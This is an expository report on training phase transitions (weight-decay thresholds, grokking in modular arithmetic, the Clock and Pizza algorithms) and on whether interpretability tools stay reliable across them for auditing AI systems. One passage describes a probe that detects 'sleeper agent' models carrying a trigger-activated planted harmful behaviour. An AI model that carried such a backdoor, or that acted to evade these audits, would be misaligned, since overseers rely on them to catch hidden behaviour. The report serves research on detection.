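# Phase transitions in training and the reliability of interpretability tools

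## What interpretability tools claim, and what a phase transition is

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, while ordinary testing looks only at its outputs. An interpretability tool takes the network's internal numbers and produces a claim about them, such as that the network tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Auditors who look for hidden or dangerous behaviour in AI systems would like to rely on such claims. But researchers check a tool on particular networks trained with particular settings, and in some networks a small change in settings produces a different kind of solution. A tool that works on one network may therefore fail on another trained with almost identical settings.

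### Networks and their settings

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a layer as a map that multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and then applies a fixed non-linear function to each coordinate. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the network's *weights*, which stay the same from one input to the next. The values that the layers compute for a given input are the *activations*, and one coordinate of a layer is a *neuron*. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates such layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

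Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the *loss*, which mostly measures error on the training data. *Hyperparameters* are choices people make about this process, such as the number of layers, the amount of data and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). One that matters throughout this report is *weight decay*, or L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) write the penalty as the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a strength β. Practitioners use it to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero and fitting the data moves some of them away, so the trained network is a compromise between the two.

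A low loss does not show which solution training has found. Levine gives the example of networks trained on the multiplication table of a finite group. Several algorithms fit the training examples equally well, and two networks with the same loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs because they run different algorithms. This is a large part of why researchers examine the internals of networks.

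### The tools

Most tools look for *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. The structure is often a direction, and the further the activation vector extends that way, the more strongly the concept is present. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

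A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. Levine's example uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If a weighted sum of the activations at the last word exceeds some threshold whenever the subject is plural, that weighted sum is a probe for grammatical number. In *steering*, the researcher adds a vector to the activations and checks whether the output shifts, in this example from "is" towards "are". A probe shows that information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Steering shows that the vector influences the output, but the vector may change several features at once, and one that works for one model or task may not work for another.

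*Circuit analysis* tries to find the part of a network that carries out a given behaviour. The researcher treats the computation as a graph, with attention heads, layers or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and searches for a small subgraph, or circuit, that accounts for the behaviour. To test the circuit, the researcher checks whether removing it damages the behaviour and whether the behaviour survives when only the circuit is kept. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

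A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activations have dimensions, to allow for superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The SAE's loss adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients to the reconstruction error, so that it uses only a few entries for any one input. Researchers name each entry after inspecting the inputs that activate it. An SAE is itself a trained network with its own hyperparameters, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among its known problems. Levine asks whether the dictionary recovers features that the network uses or is just a convenient new coordinate system.

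*Activation oracles* answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Researchers train a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, on triples of an activation, a question and an answer. In LatentQA, one such method, the activation might come from a prompt that asks for a boastful tone, and the question is how the assistant will write. The oracle may fail by reconstructing the original text from the activation and guessing the answer from that text, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is common and severe in existing systems.

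### Three standards for a tool that works

Papers that call a tool successful can mean quite different things by it, and three standards are worth separating.

*Recovery* is agreement with a structure that the researcher already knows. The researcher generates data from known features, or plants a known behaviour in a network, and checks whether the tool finds it. This gives a clear score but requires a ground truth, which in practice limits it to small or deliberately constructed networks.

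In a *causal test*, the researcher intervenes on the network and checks whether the output changes as the tool's reading predicts. They might delete the direction that a probe found, or swap an activation between two inputs and see whether the output follows the swap. The test requires no ground truth, but both negative and positive results can mislead. Deleting a direction may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and a steering vector may change the behaviour by a route the network never normally uses.

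*Discovery* means that the tool reveals a behaviour the auditor did not know about. This is the purpose of auditing, and it is also the hardest standard to test, because somebody has to know the answer to score the result. Researchers usually test it with a model organism, which one group deliberately trains to have a behaviour that another group then looks for. A fair test also compares auditors who use the tool with auditors who only read the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools for reading activations gave no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions.

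A tool can meet one of these standards and miss the others. The survey describes a probe for "sleeper agents", models with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. The probe's direction came from generic pairs of answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This is excellent recovery, but it is no evidence that the model's behaviour depends on that direction. The designers attribute the success to the large distance between the two groups of activations, which many directions would have picked up.

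### Phases, transitions and crossovers

The vocabulary for abrupt change comes from physics. A *control parameter* is a quantity the experimenter sets, like the temperature of a magnet or the weight decay of a network. An *order parameter* is a measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, like the magnet's average magnetisation. A *phase diagram* shows which phase results at each combination of control parameter values. For networks, the counterpart of a phase is a *training regime*, a range of settings that yields networks of the same qualitative kind.

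In a *continuous* transition, the order parameter reaches zero without jumping, but its rate of change shifts suddenly. In a *discontinuous* transition, the order parameter jumps. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, applied an older classification from physics to training. They consider the lowest loss attainable at each value of a hyperparameter, and call a transition nth-order if the nth derivative of that loss is the first to be discontinuous. In this scheme, discontinuous transitions are first-order and continuous ones are second-order.

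A *crossover* is a fast change that stays smooth. In most physical systems, the difference between a crossover and a true phase transition appears only in the limit of large size, because random fluctuations smooth out every jump in a small system. Unlike a crossover, a true transition sharpens as the system grows. Transitions in the exact minimum of a loss are an exception because there is no noise to smooth them out, so even a network with two weights can have one.

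Interpretability papers often use "phase transition" more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. Many of the shifts they discuss happen as a single network trains. But when a tool's track record comes from one model and the audit concerns another, the auditor's problem is closer to comparing finished networks trained with different settings.

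### A transition worked by hand

The smallest useful example is a chain of layers that takes a number x and multiplies it by a weight at each layer, with no non-linear function. In the training data the output always equals the input, so the target slope is 1, and x² averages 1. All layers have the same weight u. This assumption has some support, since Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) show in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* that under weight decay the differences in size between layers shrink exponentially during training. The loss is half the squared error plus w/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where w is the strength of the weight decay.

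With two layers the network multiplies x by u², so u² is the learned slope, and the loss is

L = (1 − u²)²/2 + w u².

Its derivative with respect to u is 2u(u² − 1 + w), which is zero at u = 0 and, if w is below 1, also at u² = 1 − w. In that case u = 0 is a local maximum, so training moves away from it and settles at slope 1 − w. As w rises, the slope falls linearly to zero at w = 1 and stays there. Because the slope has a corner at w = 1 but no jump, this is a continuous transition, with the slope as order parameter and w as control parameter.

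A third layer makes the slope u³ and the loss

L = (1 − u³)²/2 + 1.5 w u².

The derivative is now 3u(w − u + u⁴). The point u = 0 is still a solution, but it is now a local minimum for every positive w, because near zero the penalty grows like u² while the gain in accuracy grows only like u³. Any other solution satisfies w = u − u⁴. The right-hand side is at most about 0.472, so when w is above that value, zero is the only solution. When w is below it, there are two more solutions. The larger is a second minimum, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the two minima.

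The loss at u = 0 is 1/2. To find where the two minima tie, we set the loss at the other minimum equal to 1/2 and cancel u², which gives 1.5w = u − u⁴/2. Substituting w = u − u⁴ leaves u/2 = u⁴, so the learned slope u³ is 1/2 at the tie. The weight u is then about 0.794, and w is half of that, about 0.397. The lowest-loss network has a slope of at least one half when w is below this value and ignores its input when w is above it.

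| Weight decay w | Slope, one layer | Slope, two layers | Slope, three layers (lowest loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The one-layer column is ordinary linear regression, where the slope is 1/(1 + w) and never reaches zero. Ziyin and Ueda proved that linear networks of any width also follow this pattern, with no transition without a hidden layer, a continuous transition with one hidden layer (two layers of weights) and a discontinuous transition with more. Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the contrast between continuous and discontinuous transitions numerically, although their abstract swaps the two cases by mistake.

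The total loss gives little warning of the jump. Between w = 0.39 and w = 0.40, the lowest attainable loss rises only from 0.493 to 0.5, and Ziyin and Ueda proved that it can never jump in a network of finite depth. At the threshold, though, the error part of the loss jumps from 0.125 to 0.5 and the penalty part drops from 0.375 to zero.

Testing a range of settings doesn't help either if the range stops short. Barez and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters as the spread of a result across the tested settings, divided by its mean. For the three-layer slope, that figure is a reassuring 0.24 across w = 0.30, 0.35 and 0.39, but adding w = 0.40 raises it to 1.5.

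The settings also don't fully determine the network's final state. At w = 0.30, a three-layer chain that starts with weights above about 0.31 settles at a slope of 0.65, while one that starts below that shrinks to zero and stays there, even though zero is the worse solution. Noise in training can carry a network over the barrier between the two solutions, but Ladewig and colleagues point out that this is rare. The network's state therefore depends on its history as well as on the current value of w, an effect called *hysteresis*.

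Ladewig and colleagues show that, in a network with many inputs and outputs and for suitably aligned data, each feature (an independent direction in the correlations between input and output) has its own threshold. The stronger the correlation, the more weight decay it takes to remove the feature. In their example the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. The thresholds equal these strengths in a two-layer network, and their formula puts them at about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.08 in a three-layer network. A phase diagram for one feature plots its strength against weight decay, with a line separating "learned" from "absent". Raising the weight decay w from 0.17 to 0.19 in the three-layer network moves the middle feature across this line, so it disappears entirely from the best solution, while the strongest feature barely changes.

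It is less clear how much of this holds in realistic networks. Ladewig and colleagues found similar jumps in small non-linear networks, including one trained on images of handwritten digits, but only at fairly strong weight decay. In the digit network, the sudden onsets disappeared and the linear description failed when weight decay was below about 0.02. The most accurate networks use weak weight decay, so the chain is better taken as a proof that such jumps can happen than as a model of any deployed system.

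### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose an auditor has a tool that reads the weight u. In the three-layer chain, assuming that training finds the lowest loss, it reads 0.79 just below the threshold and 0 just above. In the two-layer chain, it reads 0.1 at w = 0.99 and 0 from w = 1 onwards. All of these readings are correct, so the tool remains equally accurate even when the three-layer network changes abruptly.

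Suppose the auditor adds a rule that the network "uses its input" if the weight exceeds 0.5. The rule is right at every value of w for the three-layer chain, which changes in a jump, because its weight is either zero or at least 0.63. The two-layer chain changes gradually, and its weight drops below 0.5 at w = 0.75, where the slope is still 0.25. The rule is then wrong until the slope reaches zero at w = 1, which is a quarter of the range from w = 0 to w = 1.

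The activation after the first layer is u times x, so a probe can recover x perfectly by rescaling whenever u is not zero. In the two-layer chain, the probe therefore gives the same result at w = 0.01, where the slope is 0.99, and at w = 0.99, where the slope is 0.01. A causal test would distinguish the two networks, because deleting the activation at w = 0.99 changes the output by only 0.01x.

Any argument that phase transitions undermine interpretability tools thus contains three separate claims:

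- The network changes abruptly as a control parameter moves.
- The tool's accuracy changes, measured against a ground truth known by other means.
- The change in the network causes the change in accuracy.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if the network changed abruptly and the tool's accuracy dropped at the same setting, the change might not have caused the drop, because moving a hyperparameter has several effects. For example, more weight decay also shrinks the activations, which alone could make a tool with a fixed threshold fail. The three-layer chain suggests a better-controlled experiment. Both kinds of network are stable at w = 0.30, so a researcher can train one of each with identical settings, changing only the starting weights, and run the same tool on both. If the tool's accuracy differs between them, the value of w cannot explain the difference.

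## Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

The linear chains in the previous section change abruptly as weight decay varies, while small networks that learn modular addition do so during a single training run. These networks' solutions are complicated enough to contain structure for interpretability tools to detect. Researchers have worked out in detail how some of the networks compute their answers, so we can check a tool's results against a known mechanism.

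### The task and the delay

In addition modulo p, the count returns to zero when it reaches p, as on a clock with p hours. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A researcher trains a network on a random part of the table and tests it on the rest. The network can fit the training part by memorising the answer to each pair, which doesn't help with other pairs, or by learning a rule that produces the whole table.

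In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small transformers often reach 100 per cent training accuracy early, while test accuracy stays low for a long time and then climbs to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113. It fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

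### Four phases of learning

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simpler network that learns ordinary addition of small numbers. It stores a vector for each number, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. The geometric arrangement of the vectors explains how the network generalises. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as the vectors for 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. When all the vectors are evenly spaced on a line, any two pairs of numbers with the same total also have the same vector sum, so the network can complete the whole addition table.

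Two training examples with the same total push the vectors towards one of these coincidences. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for the numbers 0 to 9, about 40 per cent of the table is needed to force all the vectors onto a line. Trained networks showed a threshold at about the same fraction. Just above it they took a long time to generalise, and with more data they generalised sooner.

They then trained the network with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases. In their definitions, validation accuracy is accuracy on held-out pairs, which this section also calls test accuracy.

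| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

On the resulting map, a high decoder learning rate leads to memorisation when weight decay is weak and to confusion when it is strong. Grokking lies in a band between memorisation and comprehension. Liu and colleagues interpret the map as a competition between the number vectors and the decoder. If the decoder learns much faster than the vectors can become organised, it memorises the training pairs. If it learns extremely slowly, the network eventually generalises, but only after a long time.

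They found a similar map for a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, where some weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation considerably. Strong dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removed the delay. They also produced grokking in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. They concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen settings.

The borders on such a map are partly a matter of convention. A network that generalises after 95,000 steps counts as grokking, while one that would have needed 105,000, more than the training budget, counts as memorisation, although both may be heading for the same solution. A sharp line between these two phases may only mark where a smoothly growing delay exceeds the budget, so it is not evidence of a phase transition in the sense of the previous section.

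### Two sweeps from 2026

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the delay depends on the width of the network, the fraction of the table used for training, the learning rate and the weight decay. The study covered 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria calls all of these "grokked", including some with a delay of only about 100 steps, which Liu and colleagues would class as comprehension.

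A regression on the 297 runs gave

T ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) H^(−0.27),

where T is the number of steps to generalisation, D the fraction of the table, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and H the width. Doubling the training data thus makes generalisation about 4.1 times faster. Doubling the weight decay makes it 1.6 times faster, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in log T, or 82 per cent with interactions between the settings.

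Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly all runs generalised at λ = 1.0 and above, but fewer than 60 per cent did at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical value near 1.0 the memorising solution is stable, so more training would not help. The data support this only weakly. The sweep tried just four values of λ, and in one configuration with λ = 0.1 all five random seeds generalised, after about 13,000 steps on average. The boundary may also have a simpler explanation. According to the regression formula, generalisation takes about 4.4 times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.0, so a network that needs 40,000 steps at λ = 1.0 would need about 175,000 at λ = 0.1 and miss the cutoff. A smooth slowdown would therefore produce a similar boundary when training stops after a fixed number of steps.

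Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, offer a geometric account. They define the low-loss region for a set of examples as all the weight settings that give a loss below some threshold on those examples. If the regions for the training pairs and the validation pairs largely coincide, a network that fits the training pairs also generalises at once. If they overlap only in part, training can enter the region for the training pairs outside the overlap, where the network has memorised those pairs but does not yet generalise. Because the training loss is still slightly above zero, the weights keep moving, and grokking happens if they later drift into the overlap.

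To test the account, Tian and colleagues changed only the way they split the table. Since a + b = b + a, a random half of the table contains at least one version of about 75 per cent of all sums. They made a split for p = 97 that always kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side, which lowered this coverage to 50 per cent without changing the number of training examples. With the same network and settings, grokking disappeared in all ten repetitions. It came back when they separated enough mirrored pairs to bring coverage to about 68 per cent. With ordinary random splits, it appeared somewhere between 64 and 70 per cent coverage.

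The experiment shows that two networks with identical settings and equally large training sets can end up in different phases. It is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation, because the older idea of a critical amount of data explains the result equally well if mirrored pairs, such as (a, b) and (b, a), count as one example. Nobody can measure the volume of a low-loss region in so many dimensions, so Tian and colleagues rely on indirect evidence.

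One of these signs is that the phase map changes with the size of the problem. Tian and colleagues swept learning rate and weight decay for the harder task of computing x^y modulo m, at several moduli from 97 to 1,997. As the modulus grows, memorisation becomes rarer and eventually vanishes, while comprehension appears and spreads. Grokking occurs mainly at intermediate moduli. They take this to mean that a larger table constrains the network more tightly and brings the two regions together.

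A larger modulus also changes the task, so they ran another series with the modulus fixed at 1,997 and a growing range of values for x and y. Memorisation again gave way to comprehension as the range grew, but grokking did not appear at any size. It reappeared at intermediate sizes when they fixed the modulus at 997. Part of the shift may come from the training budget. By their formula, the largest table in the fixed-modulus series gets about 62,000 weight updates and the smallest gets 150,000, so some networks classed as confused may have run out of time. Even so, the maps show that learning rate and weight decay alone do not determine the phase, since the same pair of settings can give memorisation on a small table and comprehension on a large one.

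### The algorithm in a network that generalises

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds. It treats each number as an angle on a dial with 113 marks. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. The computation then has three steps:

- The embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
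- The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

A single frequency could pick out the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. The correct answer gets a cosine of 1, and for any frequency some wrong answer gets 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the margin because all five cosines are 1 for the correct answer and largely cancel for wrong answers.

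Strong causal tests support this account. If it is correct, ten directions in the neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry all the relevant information. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73). When they kept only these directions, the loss fell by half. Deleting all the other frequencies from the outputs cut the loss by 70 per cent. They found broadly the same algorithm with other depths, amounts of data and moduli, although some networks use a different circuit for the same task, as the next section describes.

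### Gradual measures and a sudden jump

Once researchers know the five frequencies, they can look for them in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures for doing this. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

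Training divides into three periods:

| Period | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the outputs give almost no sign that the network is replacing one way of answering with another. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. A likely reason for the delay is that both mechanisms contribute to the same outputs. On training pairs they both favour the right answer, so one can replace the other without affecting accuracy. On unseen pairs, the memorised part adds scores unrelated to the right answer, which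 outweigh the circuit's contribution until weight decay has shrunk them.

However, whether the internal change looks gradual depends on the measure. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are, and this concentration rises sharply during cleanup, at the same time as test accuracy. The restricted loss curve also bends when the jump in test accuracy begins.

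The two loss measures are also of limited use for prediction, because they depend on frequencies that the researcher gets from the fully trained network. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from a completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no criterion for predicting when the jump will come.

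A partly formed Fourier pattern does not guarantee that a network will generalise later. In the networks that Tian and colleagues trained on their symmetric split, some frequencies still stood out, though much less clearly than after grokking. An observer who used that pattern as a progress measure would have expected validation accuracy to improve, but it never recovered.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a signal that requires no knowledge of the finished circuit. They measured *synergy*, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly beyond what they carry separately, in a small network learning addition modulo 97. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 showed a peak in synergy early in training and later generalised. Networks with weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy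 and never generalised. They call the result preliminary. With only these four settings, it is unclear whether synergy distinguishes networks that will generalise from those that will memorise, or only from those that heavy weight decay keeps from learning much at all.

### Reading a network that has only memorised

Much less is known about the memorising phase, and most of the findings are negative. Liu and colleagues projected their transformer's number vectors onto a plane with two standard methods and saw no structure while the network was memorising, but a circle when it generalised. They caution that any projection can miss structure that exists. They found some of the structure needed for generalisation even in the untrained vectors, by projecting them onto the directions that mattered at the end of training. A researcher would need the finished network to identify those directions.

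In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the five frequencies play no part during memorisation. They suggest that a memorised solution spreads over all frequencies, so deleting a few hardly affects it. This does not explain how a memorising network gets from a pair of numbers to the stored answer, whereas the Fourier account gives the steps that a generalising network follows.

An auditor who looked for the Fourier circuit in a memorising network would correctly find nothing, but would not learn what the network does instead. If a general-purpose tool, such as a projection or a sparse autoencoder, shows no clear pattern, the result is harder to interpret. The network may contain no compact structure, or it may contain structure the tool cannot show, and the researcher cannot tell which without a ground truth for the memorised solution.

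### Sparse autoencoders across the transition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer holds. After training an SAE on the layer's activations, they compute each dictionary entry's share of the total activation, p₁, p₂ and so on, and define the number of *effective features* as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

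Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70 per cent of the activation and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and superposition is present when this ratio exceeds 1. In 100 toy models where the correct value could be computed directly from the weights, the SAE-based estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

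Bereska and colleagues applied a measure of the number of effective features to a small network with 48 hidden neurons as it learned addition modulo 53 from 40 per cent of the addition table. The number of effective features dropped sharply just as the network generalised. An independent estimate of the network's complexity, the local learning coefficient, declined more smoothly over the same period, though the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers suggest that the network first memorises answers using many overlapping features, then reorganises those features into a compact representation of the rule.

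This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment used one random seed, and checkpoints 250 steps apart would hide any shorter lead or lag. Bereska and colleagues also note that a poor reconstruction can lower the count, and that SAEs with different settings can give different counts for the same network. They validated the measure in toy models with known features. In the modular arithmetic network, they had no list of true features to compare with the SAE's dictionary, so the drop in F does not show whether the SAE became more or less accurate.

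In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did compare an SAE with known labels. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to name the mentor and then the mentor's classmate. Its training resembled grokking. The loss fell smoothly, but validation accuracy stayed low for many epochs before it jumped.

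The SAE in this study is unusual because it learns partly from labels. Yang and colleagues reserved one dictionary entry for each of the 20 relations and trained the SAE to activate the matching entry at each step of the answer. They then measured how often the most active reserved entry was the correct one, where chance would give 5 per cent. For the step that names the intermediate person, the figure was 38.4 per cent at epoch 10 and 100 per cent at epoch 40. It reached 100 per cent before validation accuracy jumped, which Yang and colleagues describe as a lag between "knowing" and "showing".

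The evidence doesn't fully support that description. Both relations appear in the question, so the information is in the model's input from the start. The relation probably becomes more clearly available at the point where the model produces each name. The labels also impose part of the structure. According to the paper, the one-to-one match between relations and entries comes from the SAE's training and need not reflect how the model organises the information by itself.

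The reserved entries meet the recovery standard almost perfectly but largely fail a causal test, which is a further reason for caution. Yang and colleagues strengthened the entry for a different relation and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In the two-relation task this worked at most 7.9 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent in a simpler task with one relation. An ordinary SAE did worse, at under 3 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model using information from many positions in the text, which a change at a single position cannot redirect.

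### Whether readability comes before generalisation

These experiments do not give a single answer about timing. Some measures change before test accuracy rises and others change with it.

| Measure | What the researcher must know in advance | Timing relative to the rise in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | The frequencies in the finished network | Thousands of epochs earlier |
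| Reserved SAE entries (Yang and colleagues) | The relation in every question | Earlier |
| Synergy between neurons (Clauw and colleagues) | Nothing about the solution | Early peak, on preliminary evidence |
| Concentration on a few frequencies (Nanda and colleagues) | That the solution is periodic | At the same time |
| Projection of the number vectors (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing about the solution | At the same time |
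| Effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | Nothing about the solution | At the same time |

Apart from synergy, the measures that change early isolate something the researcher has already identified, while those that change at generalisation summarise a whole layer or set of weights. The account of cleanup suggests that memorised answers make up much of what these summaries measure, and hide the new circuit until they are gone. Measurements at the same checkpoints in Nanda and colleagues' network support this, since restricted loss changed early and the overall concentration changed late. Across the other studies the pattern is only suggestive, because the networks and tasks differ and nobody has applied all these measures to one training run.

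If the pattern holds, an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't use the measures that give early warning, because they require knowledge of the mechanism or labels for the concept. The measures the auditor can use don't change until ordinary testing on held-out data would also reveal the new ability.

The evidence here best supports the first of the previous section's three claims, at least for behaviour. Test accuracy changes abruptly during training, although part of the mechanism behind it grows gradually. Only Yang and colleagues' experiment bears directly on the second claim, because it compares a tool's readings with known labels at different stages of training. The tool's accuracy rose from 38.4 to 100 per cent, but the tool was an SAE that had learned from those labels. The third claim, that the change in the network causes the change in the tool's accuracy, remains untested.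 Comparing early and late checkpoints cannot settle it, because much else changes during training. Tian and colleagues' two ways of splitting the table offer a better comparison, because they produce one network that generalises and one that only memorises, with the same architecture, settings, number of examples and length of training. A researcher could plant a known feature in both networks, for instance by training each to output both the sum and whether *a* is even, and then check whether an ordinary SAE recovers that feature equally well from each.

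## Two algorithms for modular addition

The networks in the previous section differed in whether they generalised, so ordinary testing could distinguish them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks that all add correctly but seem to do it in two different ways. The method a network uses depends on its attention strength and layer width. This is the cleanest known example of networks with equal accuracy and different internals, although later researchers dispute how different the internals are.

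Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. In the standard version, the attention layer uses the input to set how much each position takes from the other. In the constant-attention version, every position always takes equally from both, so attention does little more than add the two numbers' embeddings. Both versions reach 100 per cent accuracy.

### The Clock: multiplying rotations

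The Clock is Zhong and colleagues' name for the Fourier algorithm of the previous section. It is easiest to follow on a dial with 12 marks, 30° apart. To add 10 and 3, the network places them at 300° and 90°, so their embeddings are the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), the cosine and sine of each angle. It then multiplies coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

- cosine: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
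- sine: (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is the mark for 1, and 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. As before, the score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers.

The algorithm multiplies one input's coordinates by the other's. A standard attention layer can compute these products because it multiplies embeddings by attention weights that depend on the input, but a layer whose attention weights are constant can't.

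### The Pizza: reading the midpoint

The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two embeddings. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It points at half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, opposite 15° on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the points nearest that line form two opposite pizza slices.

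To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. Absolute values are enough for this because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons compute absolute values easily, since the usual neuron function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and |x| is therefore ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), Zhong and colleagues' example circuit computes |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 10 and 3, these are 0.183 and 0.095, the coordinates of a point at about 27°, and the nearest mark is again 1.

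The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. This factor is the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. With 59 marks no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the factor is still only 0.027. The network gets round this by using several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial are usually not on another.

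### Two measures that separate them

*Gradient symmetry* (the paper calls it "gradient symmetricity") is the cosine similarity between an output score's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. In a pure Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In a pure Clock, the gradients are unit vectors at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs of a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.99 in their typical constant-attention network and 0.33 in their typical standard one.

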